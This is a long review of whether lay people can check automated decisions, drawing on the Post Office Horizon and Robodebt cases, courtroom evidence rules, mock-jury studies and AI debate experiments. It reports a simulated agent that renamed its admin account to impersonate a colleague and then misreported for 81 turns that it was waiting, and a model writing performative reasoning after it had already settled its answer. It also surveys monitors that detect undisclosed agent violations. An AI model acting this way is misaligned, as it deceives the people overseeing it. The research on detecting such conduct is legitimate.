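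In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters," and this sentence depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably guess that it depended on an earlier sentence repeating the facts of the problem.

The 80 participants all had university degrees, and each answered 50 questions. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time.

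Written reasoning may still help people find errors, since a reader who fails this test could notice a wrong price or an arithmetic mistake. The questions were also unusual, because the model still had the facts of the sprint problem after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated them. But the results are a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a record of why the model did something.

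A model can also keep writing out reasoning after it has in effect settled on an answer. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a model was 97% committed to its final answer at the first step, then wrote ten more steps of correct calculations. A reader would naturally assume that the calculations had led to the answer.

### Misconduct

All the experiments on people so far concern mistakes or whether a log is coherent. Misconduct is a different problem because the result may still be correct. For example, if the aquarium agent had logged in to a stranger's membership account to find the pass price, the price it reported might have been right.

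Wang and colleagues describe a case in which misconduct and error occurred together. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some files. It was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator, and it changed its own account name to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

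A reader who followed only those reports would have learned about the delay but not the name change, which was one of 201 events in the log. To recognize the change as a violation, the reader would have had to notice it and know that the task did not allow the agent to change user accounts.

A reader needs the rules as well as the log to recognise misconduct. The aquarium family can compare the final answer with the prices on the website. But a claimant who sees that an agent opened her counselling notes cannot tell whether it was allowed to unless the agency tells her which files it may use. She would also need the agent's instructions, because an official may have told it to open the notes, in which case the misconduct was the official's. A claimant could not check this at New Zealand's ACC, which redacted its model's instructions.

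A record of human approval is weak evidence that an action was proper. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one action after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. A log could therefore show that a person approved every step even if they read none of them.

Research on finding misconduct in logs has mostly tested software:

- *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents an AI tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks whether the agent followed them. In 424 logs of simulated customer service, it found violations that did not show up in scores based only on the outcome.
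- *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used language models to search logs for shortcuts and other unwanted behaviour. It points out that a test may give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details.
- *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that the agent did not tell the user about, including departures from the user's instructions.

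One reason to rely on software is the amount of text in the logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that longer agent tasks have made logs increasingly difficult to analyse by hand.

The closest evidence about people comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which participants supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. The screen showed the agent's written plan next to its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. But the manipulation came from the websites rather than the agent, and participants watched the agent work instead of reading its log afterwards.

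None of these studies gave people a set of logs, some containing a forbidden action, and counted how many of those actions people flagged. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Every log could end in a correct result, so that checking the answer would not reveal the misconduct. Only some participants would get the agent's rules, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as misconduct caught. Until someone does this with lay people, nobody will know how often they would notice a forbidden action.

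## What has happened when software records were used against people?

In Britain's Post Office scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, many people knew that a computer had produced a wrong result about them, but the organisations relying on the result did not believe them when they said so. Sub-postmasters could not prove what had gone wrong, because the Post Office and its supplier held the records of software faults. Simple arithmetic was enough to explain Robodebt's mistake, but people had to find old payslips to disprove their debts. Comprehension is a bigger obstacle for jurors, who have no first-hand knowledge to check the software's result against.

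### Shortfalls in branch accounts

From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters own most branches and run them as independent businesses. They entered each transaction on a terminal, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If they counted less than that, the accounts showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded the money from the sub-postmaster.

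Theft can cause a shortfall between the cash recorded and the cash in the branch, but so can a typing mistake, a customer who receives too much change or a software fault. In 2015, a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the sub-postmaster pressed the key again, and Horizon ended up recording the delivery four times. Horizon now showed £32,000 when the safe held £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000.

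That fault left a visible clue because the same delivery appeared four times. Other faults were harder to see. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, stopped a branch's terminals from sharing data properly, so a transfer entered on one terminal could be missing from another.

Sub-postmasters knew whether they had taken any money. They could not be as sure about their staff and had no way to tell a software fault from a mistake at the counter. Maria was in a better position with HMRC because she knew which fact in her record was wrong.

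Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he defended himself because he could not afford a lawyer. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to show they were wrong. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been "working properly in all material respects". Castleton had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 and went bankrupt.

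### The records sub-postmasters did not have

The evidence that could have helped Castleton was mostly in Fujitsu's hands.

| Record | What it could show | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Branch reports | Recent transactions, cash and stock | The sub-postmaster, for a few weeks |
| Full audit data | Every transaction, including some details missing from branch reports | Fujitsu, which supplied it when the Post Office asked |
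| Known Error Log | Faults that Fujitsu had recognised, and how its staff should deal with them | Fujitsu |
| Incident reports | What engineers found when they looked into a particular problem | Fujitsu |

Few sub-postmasters could have made sense of the Known Error Log by themselves. Knowing that it existed would still have helped them, because many recall the helpline telling them that nobody else was having problems. A lawyer could also have given the log to an expert.

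Seema Misra stood trial in 2010, accused of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. Her defence expert asked for more of Horizon's records than he received. The prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer and argued that a fault in the computer would have been obvious to its user. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

People who use software often miss its faults, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did, and a sub-postmaster could not see the system's internal workings. The prosecution's argument may well have sounded like common sense to the jurors, who could only have judged it properly if they had known about the faults Fujitsu had already recorded.

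Many of the other cases never went before a jury. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft. The scandal therefore gives more evidence about what accused people can prove than about how well jurors judge software.

### A warning in the number of convictions

Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that courts convicted an average of six sub-postmasters or staff a year in the seven years before Horizon was introduced. The rate then rose by 766%, which would be about 52 a year. Horizon might have been catching thieves who had previously escaped, or it might have been creating false shortfalls. Unlike a sub-postmaster with one set of accounts, the Post Office was able to notice the rise and ask which explanation was correct.

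Even a very reliable system could have caused such a rise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software creates a large false shortfall in 1 of every 10,000 monthly accounts, or about 14 a year. If thefts cause another six shortfalls a year, about 70% of all the shortfalls are false, even though the software got 99.99% of the accounts right. Anyone who inferred from "99.99% reliable" that a particular shortfall was almost certainly real would be committing a version of the prosecutor's fallacy.

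### What the 2019 judgment found

A group of 555 claimants sued the Post Office. The Post Office at first resisted giving them the Known Error Log, but the claimants' expert eventually examined thousands of its entries.

*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains that the Post Office had relied in its prosecutions on a presumption that computers work properly. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in the Post Office's Horizon software could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and had done so many times. He called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust", but found a later version much better.

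He also found that Fujitsu's staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. Without records of Fujitsu's access, even a careful reader of the accounts could not have told whether the branch or Fujitsu had made an entry.

The claimants won by pooling their cases, which brought them funding, lawyers and an expert. Legal and funding costs used up most of the £57.75 million settlement. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

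### The presumption that computers work

Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a document produced by a computer only if they showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault would not have affected the document. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 set this rule. When the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on it in 1995, the Post Office's lawyers called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly. The commission recommended repealing the rule, and Parliament did so.

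Courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence otherwise. According to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant only has to show that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. But a defendant usually needs the error records to show a possible fault, and may not get them without first giving a reason to doubt the software.

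However, the old rule offered only weak protection. In the 1993 shoplifting case *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords decided that a store detective could vouch for a shop's computerised tills. The witness had to be familiar with the system but did not have to be a computer expert. Someone who used Horizon every day and had never noticed a fault might have satisfied that test.

The Post Office also prosecuted people under the old rule. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for sub-postmasters, has said that it prosecuted a Northumberland postmistress in 1998 and that her conviction has since been overturned (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). He says that Capture, an earlier program used by some sub-postmasters, was wrong and relied on corrupted floppy disks. In March 2026, the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal,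 and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

### Attempts to change the presumption

The government's call for evidence closed in April 2025. Ministers wanted any reform to cover results generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or a fraud detector's output, but to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. A rule that covered those as well could slow a very large number of prosecutions.

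In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that her amendment would have allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for sub-postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through court rules instead. He quoted the minister's letter on stricter practice in other countries, such as Germany, where a system must pass formal tests before a court can rely on its output. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

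In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's mistake "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged" (Parallel Parliament). Abolishing the presumption would make the prosecution prove that the software was reliable, but the defence would still need records to test that proof.

The changes that followed were much narrower. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, and approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts encourage prosecutors to comply with existing conditions for hearsay and business records, which deal largely with where the information in a record came from and whether it was accurate. At Dalmellington, the £8,000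 was accurate, but Horizon processed it incorrectly.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made the next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), in June. The rules contained nothing about computer evidence and left the presumption in place.

The presumption fits newer software badly. In a submission to the government, Probable Futures called both the presumption and section 69 outdated, because the criminal justice system now uses AI models whose outputs are uncertain. A face recognition program that picks the wrong person in 2% of searches may be working as its makers intended. Even with proof that it was "working properly", a court would not know whether a particular search was one of the 2%.

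### Robodebt's arithmetic

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had yearly totals from their employers. When the two did not seem to match, the welfare department often divided the yearly total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

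Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing during 13 fortnights on benefits. Her yearly total is $26,000, so her average is $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. Suppose, as a simplified version of the real rules, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

| | Her actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
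|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $1,950 |
| Benefit she received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of $5,850. Suppose another woman earns $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights and reports no income while she is on benefits. Her yearly total is also $26,000, and she does owe $5,850. The tax record is accurate for both women, but even a skilled official could not tell from it which of them had been honest.

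### Why objections to Robodebt failed

Many people saw at once that their debt was wrong, because they knew when they had been out of work, but it was harder to see why it was wrong. In its early letters, the department asked people to confirm or correct their yearly income. The yearly figure was often right, so an honest person would confirm it, and the software would then average it across fortnights. A sentence such as "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight" would have shown most readers the mistake.

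Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on this kind of averaging. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, reached the same conclusion in several cases in 2017. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same problem did not learn of them.

To prove the mistake, the woman in the example would need payslips or bank statements for each fortnight, sometimes from years earlier and for a job with an employer that had since closed. The department had the legal power to get payroll records from employers, but it saved money by leaving that work to the people it accused. If they could not produce the records, the department treated the debt as real.

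The Australian government claimed that Deanna Amato, a council worker in Melbourne, owed more than $2,700, and took her tax refund towards the debt. After she went to court, the government obtained her fortnightly pay details and found that she owed $1.48. In November 2019 it conceded that her debt had been unlawful. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

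Castleton lacked access to the records of Horizon's faults and would have needed an expert to interpret them, whereas Amato needed only her own pay records and a calculator to show that her debt was wrong. But the department could ignore people who merely said they had reported their income correctly, and it could correct the cases of those who persisted while it continued to average everyone else's income. It stopped averaging only when a court case threatened the whole method.

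### Mock jurors and a bullet-matching program

Castleton and Amato could compare the software's result with their own experience, but a juror has to rely on what witnesses say about the software. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, tested how people respond to a program that compares bullets.

A gun's barrel leaves scratches on the bullets it fires. Examiners traditionally compare the scratches on two bullets under a microscope and judge whether they match. The program scans the scratches in three dimensions, compares their profiles and gives a score from 0 to 1. A score near 1 suggests that the same gun fired both bullets.

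The 569 participants read testimony from the trial of a man accused of attempted robbery. The only evidence linking him to the crime was a gun found in his car. There were 12 versions of the trial. Depending on the version, the examiner said that the bullets matched, that they did not match, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Some participants also read about the program's score, which always agreed with the examiner, and heard from one of its developers. Some participants saw pictures.

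| Examiner's conclusion | Program's score, if included | Participants who would convict |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.989 | 62% (112 of 182) |
| Inconclusive | 0.34 | 7% (13 of 191) |
| No match | 0.034 | 5% (10 of 196) |

Participants paid attention to the conclusion. Many also understood that a matching gun did not prove that the defendant had fired it. Those who read about a match but would not convict estimated, on average, a 76% chance that the gun had been used and a 60% chance that the defendant had committed the crime. They did not seem to mistake the program's score for the probability of guilt.

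Their ratings of the evidence were much less informative. Across all 12 versions, 89% of participants rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison at one of the top two points on a seven-point scale, and most ratings of credibility and scientific quality were also near the top. When nearly everyone gives the highest ratings, researchers cannot tell whether the program or the pictures would have raised them further. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression and suggest giving participants more reason for doubt, such as information about error rates or past wrongful convictions.

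Participants trusted the human examiner as readily as the software, and the testimony gave them little reason for doubt, so these ratings do not show that people trust software blindly. No version included a program that was faulty or contradicted the examiner, so the experiment could not measure whether people can tell when to trust a program. A better test would give half of the participants a program that its developers had tried only on one manufacturer's guns, then check whether they gave lower ratings when the crime involved another make.

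Participants found the program harder to follow than the examiner's method. Of those who read about both, 61% rated their understanding of the program 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 81% for the examiner's method. These ratings are self-reported, so they may not match how much participants actually understood.

### DNA mixtures and secret source code

Courts already use more complicated programs for mixtures of several people's DNA, such as DNA swabbed from a door handle. The laboratory may not know how many people touched the handle, and parts of some profiles may be missing. Sallavaci's *Algorithms on Trial* describes how probabilistic genotyping software analyses these mixtures. An analyst chooses the number of contributors and the two hypotheses to compare. The software then runs hundreds of thousands of calculations to weigh the combinations of profiles that could have produced the mixture,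 and gives a likelihood ratio.

Nobody could do these calculations by hand, so defendants have asked to inspect the source code, the instructions programmers wrote. The companies behind several forensic programs give no access to it. They argue that their code is a trade secret and that testing is a better check. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people, run the program on the mixture and see whether it gives the right answers. The maker of one program, TrueAllele, estimated that reading its 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

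Testing can show how often a program is wrong on samples like those tested. It may miss a fault that arises only in unusual samples, and it cannot show that the code does what its makers say it does. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert examine a DNA analysis program that New York City's laboratory had written. The expert found a step, missing from the published description, that left some of the DNA data out of the calculation in certain circumstances. The laboratory said this had little effect on results, but nobody outside it could have questioned the step's effect without seeing the code.

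American courts have disagreed about whether the defence must be allowed to examine a program's code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to let a defence expert examine TrueAllele's code under a confidentiality agreement. The next year, New York's highest court upheld a conviction that relied on results from the same program, although the defence had not seen the code.

Publishing the code would help jurors only indirectly, by helping experts find faults that they could then explain in plain words. Fujitsu's error log would not have helped most sub-postmasters directly either. Some useful questions do not require the code. For example, a juror can understand that the analyst told the program to assume three contributors, and can ask what the result would have been with four.

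### The proposed American rule on machine-generated evidence

In American federal courts, a judge must check an expert's methods before a jury hears the testimony. Under Rule 702, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, applied reliably. A lawyer might avoid this check by presenting a program's output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to output presented this way.

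In May 2025, the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the evidence rules proposed publishing a rule on machine-generated evidence for comment (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). Some lawyers have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Much of the criticism of the rule was about its scope. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", a phrase that many found vague. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", which would distinguish a program's judgement about a photograph from the photograph itself.

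In May 2026, the committee's annual *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on the rule for the time being. The committee had revised the text and planned to study it further, along with the problem of deepfakes. Utah's Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence had already taken effect in March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

The federal proposal would require the side that uses the software to show that it is reliable, the opposite of the English presumption. But it would not have covered a trial like Misra's, where an engineer testified about the system, because the existing rule on experts would apply instead. A judge's approval could also make jurors too trusting, as with expert witnesses. In December 2025, the committee tentatively decided to endorse a jury instruction like the one judges may give about expert testimony (*Report to the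 Standing Committee* (2025)). A judge could use it to tell jurors that they remain free to reject the computer's output.

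## Does hearing an opposing expert or an opposing AI help?

An opposing expert usually makes jurors trust the first expert less, whether the first expert's work was sound or flawed. In a few experiments, an opposing expert also made jurors better at recognising flawed research, mostly when the flaw was a missing control group. Debates between two AI models have helped people choose the right answer, especially when people could rely on quotations from the evidence, but nobody in those experiments judged a real decision record.

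### What courts expect of cross-examination

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over birth defects blamed on the morning sickness drug Bendectin, the US Supreme Court told judges to check that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. If judges still admitted weak science, the court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to help jurors see its faults. It called these the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

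The third safeguard, an instruction on the burden of proof, is unlikely to help much. It covers how sure jurors must be before they convict, but not how to recognise a bad study (Austin, 2013, *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*).

Cross-examination can expose a flaw only if the lawyer has noticed it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* describes a 2002 study in which Margaret Bull Kovera and others showed attorneys either a sound or a flawed study by an opposing expert. About 95% of the attorneys said they would ask the judge to exclude the study, whether it was sound or flawed. They rarely planned to ask the expert about the flaws, and they challenged the design of the sound study as often as the designs of the flawed ones. Challenging every study in this way doesn't help jurors tell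 which ones are bad.

### Does cross-examination teach jurors to see flaws?

Researchers have therefore written cross-examinations that expose the flaw. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, used a hostile work environment case. Students acting as jurors heard a psychologist describe research that either did or did not measure what she said it did. The cross-examiner asked about either her qualifications or her research methods.

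The questions about methods did not help the students tell good research from bad. According to Austin, the students relied on simpler cues instead. For example, they found a study less persuasive if its participants were students rather than workers.

Austin and Kovera had more success in an experiment published in 2015. An expert testified about an eyewitness study that either had or lacked a control group. Students who heard a long cross-examination about the study rated it more valid when it had a control group. Austin gives inconsistent accounts of the students who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials. In one, they rated both versions equally highly, and in the other they also noticed the missing control group, but less clearly.

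Four years later, Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera tested 192 mock jurors on harder flaws. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* summarises the experiment, in which a psychologist had measured a student's intelligence. In one version, she had tested only children who school officials thought might need remedial classes, so she expected a particular result. She admitted under cross-examination that this could have made the test invalid, but her admission did not help the mock jurors judge the test's quality.

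### Why opposing experts breed scepticism

In Levett and Kovera's 2008 experiment, mock jurors in a child sexual abuse case heard a defence expert whose research was of either high or low quality. Some also heard a prosecution expert, who either criticised the defence expert's methods or gave an opinion without discussing them. Jurors convicted more often after hearing either kind of prosecution expert, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound.

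In 2009 the same researchers got a slightly better result with a sexual harassment case. When the opposing expert discussed research methods, mock jurors rated a study with a control group as more valid than one without, but this did not affect their verdicts. Levett had found mainly scepticism in the three studies in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005). One of those studies also used a sexual harassment trial and may be the same experiment as the one published in 2009.

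Jurors seem to take two shortcuts when experts disagree, neither of which requires them to examine what the experts disagree about. They suspect that each expert is a "hired gun" who says whatever the client wants, and they assume that scientists in the field have not reached a consensus. According to *Expert Evidence*, these assumptions help explain jurors' scepticism.

An opposing expert can undo what jurors learned from the first expert. Austin describes a 1995 study by Cutler and Penrod in which a single expert made jurors pay more attention to how well an eyewitness could have seen the crime. When a second expert disputed the first, jurors paid less attention to those conditions and simply doubted the eyewitness more.

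A visual demonstration may help. In 2015, Jones and Kovera had an opposing expert use visual aids to show jurors the flaws in a study and how each one undermined its conclusion. Jurors who saw this became better at judging the research.

| Experiment | Flaw | Who exposed it | Did jurors judge the research better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovera and colleagues, 1999 | Study did not measure what it claimed to | Cross-examiner | No |
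| Levett and Kovera, 2008 | Missing control group or confound | Opposing expert | No, they became more sceptical |
| Levett and Kovera, 2009 | Missing control group | Opposing expert | Slightly |
| Austin and Kovera, 2015 | Missing control group | Cross-examiner | Yes |
| Jones and Kovera, 2015 | Flaws in another expert's study | Opposing expert with visual aids | Yes |
| Chorn and Kovera, 2019 | Biased testing or an unreliable test | Cross-examiner | No |

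The type of flaw probably explains much of the difference. Chorn and Kovera suggest that lay people are more familiar with the idea of a control group, and people often notice a missing one without help. Cross-examination may therefore remind jurors of an idea they already partly understand, but fail to teach them a new one in a few minutes.

The successful cross-examination in the 2015 study was longer than the one in the 1999 study, but length alone does not explain the results, because the one in the 2019 study also explained the flaw in detail and failed. The 2015 participants were students, some of whom may have studied research methods, so other jurors might not do as well.

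### A different conclusion or a warning about the method

An opposing expert can also examine the same evidence and reach a different conclusion. In a mock robbery trial with 1,716 adults, Mitchell and Garrett's *Battling to a draw* (2021) compared this with a general warning about fingerprint comparison. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) gives the share who voted to convict. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how much of the prosecution expert's effect on convictions remained.

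| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | – |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 100% |
| Defence expert explains that comparisons are subjective and can be wrong | 58% | 65% |
| Defence expert finds the print too poor to compare | 38% | 27% |
| Defence expert finds that the print is not the defendant's | 32% | 15% |

The warning about methods removed about a third of the effect, while the contrary finding removed most of it. Jurors may have found the warning hard to apply because an expert can explain that examiners sometimes make mistakes without showing that this examiner made one.

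People who thought wrongful acquittals were worse than wrongful convictions were less willing to side with the defence expert, except when that expert ruled out the defendant.

Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, tested how two kinds of defence expert affected participants' views of evidence linking ammunition to a gun. Most participants would convict on the prosecution examiner's testimony alone. When the defence also called an expert, significantly fewer would convict, and participants thought firearms examination in general was less reliable.

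Cross-examination has had less consistent effects on how jurors respond to forensic evidence. It did not affect verdicts in an earlier experiment (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020, *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*). But jurors found a forensic dentist less credible after cross-examination about subjectivity and bias (Thompson and Scurich, 2019, *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*).

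### Fewer convictions do not prove discernment

Fewer convictions would be an improvement only if the evidence were wrong. Mitchell and Garrett did not vary the quality of the prosecution's fingerprint comparison in their experiment, so their results cannot show whether jurors would have doubted a bad comparison more than a good one.

Suppose, using partly invented numbers, that half of all reported fingerprint matches are mistaken. Two opposing experts could have these effects:

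| | Convict after a correct match | Convict after a mistaken match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Expert who only makes jurors sceptical | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Expert who helps jurors discern | 76% | 40% | 58% |

Both experts lower the average conviction rate to 58%, but only the second helps jurors tell the mistaken matches from the correct ones. A researcher who measured only the average would miss this difference.

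General scepticism can still be useful when people start out too trusting. CSAFE notes that the public typically believes fingerprint experts are infallible, so some doubt is justified even if jurors apply it to every case equally.

Similarly, a warning that an agency's software makes mistakes gives a claimant a reason to doubt every decision it produces. A second review that reaches a different result would probably persuade an official much more than a general warning would. But the second review could be the wrong one, and the official would need some way to tell.

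### How AI debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two AI models argue for different answers to a question, each tries to expose the faults in the other's case, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Irving and his colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the model with the true answer should usually win, and training models to win debates should make them more honest.

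Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. They assign it the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would do no better than chance.

In an influential 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and others, judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without the story or a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. *Confirmation bias* adds that more capable single advisers persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate.

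Some of the improvement must have come from the quotations, because people without access to a story will do better if someone shows them the relevant passages. The experiment does not show how much the arguing contributed.

Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tested debate on a wide range of tasks, using weaker AI models rather than people as judges. Debate helped when only the debaters could read the source text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The results varied too much by task to summarize with a single accuracy figure.

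### Debates with human judges since 2024

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants could question AI models, which were given relevant sources and cited them.

After a debate, participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a conversation with a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The average for the single adviser conceals large changes in both directions:

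| Participant's first answer | Position of a single adviser who disagreed | Participant was right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 75% (62 of 83) |
| Right | Wrong | 49% (69 of 140) |

The adviser corrected most of the wrong answers it argued against, but also talked people out of about half of the right ones. People gave up right answers less often in debates, at least if they had mainstream views. That group switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of conversations with a single adviser.

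Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser. The gain from debate looks larger than it is because the debate group started below 50%, so guessing at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, 53 of 92 people were right, which could be due to chance. But when the researchers included people who read a debate and later discussed it in a group, about 61% of the combined sample were right after reading, which is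 very unlikely to be due to chance.

People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% had chosen the right answer. Confidence predicted accuracy much less well among people checking the work of AI agents.

Without debate, five commercial AI models answered between 85% and 93% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly. A lay person who could trust one of these models would have done better to ask it directly, but debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether the model can be trusted.

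Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can win debates. In their experiment, 369 people read a debate about a detective story they had not read. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the facts of the story, but in most debates one side also used a trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on an early piece of information.

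The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so tricks chosen without this filter might have less effect.

Only 30% of participants could identify the side that used a trick. Those who did were less likely to choose it (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else).

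Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the whole difference, because each of the four stories kept the same order throughout, and the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52%, barely better than guessing.

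### What the debate experiments have in common

| Experiment | Evidence available to the judge | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and others | Quotations checked by software | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations to supplied sources | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debaters' claims | 41% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Debaters' accounts of a story | Not measured | 63% or 41%, depending on who spoke first |

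Judges were most accurate when they had quotations they could trust. The experiments also used different questions, people and AI models, so the table doesn't prove that the quotations improved accuracy. But the pattern is consistent with the research on explanations, in which people caught more mistakes when they could check an answer easily.

In all these debate experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Judges had to choose between two answers, each defended by one debater, so they could not reject both. The jurors in Levett and Kovera's experiment could distrust everyone, and many apparently did. Someone reading an argument about a benefit decision could do the same, so debate might produce general scepticism outside the laboratory, even though the debate experiments showed little sign of it.

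A debate is also limited by the evidence the debaters have and the question they are debating. If two AI models had debated Maria's suspension using only HMRC's letter, neither could have quoted her payroll records. A debate about whether Leila's income was too low would not cover her nationality, and a debate about whether a decision was correct would not reveal that an agent had read a private file without permission.

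### AI critics and false alarms

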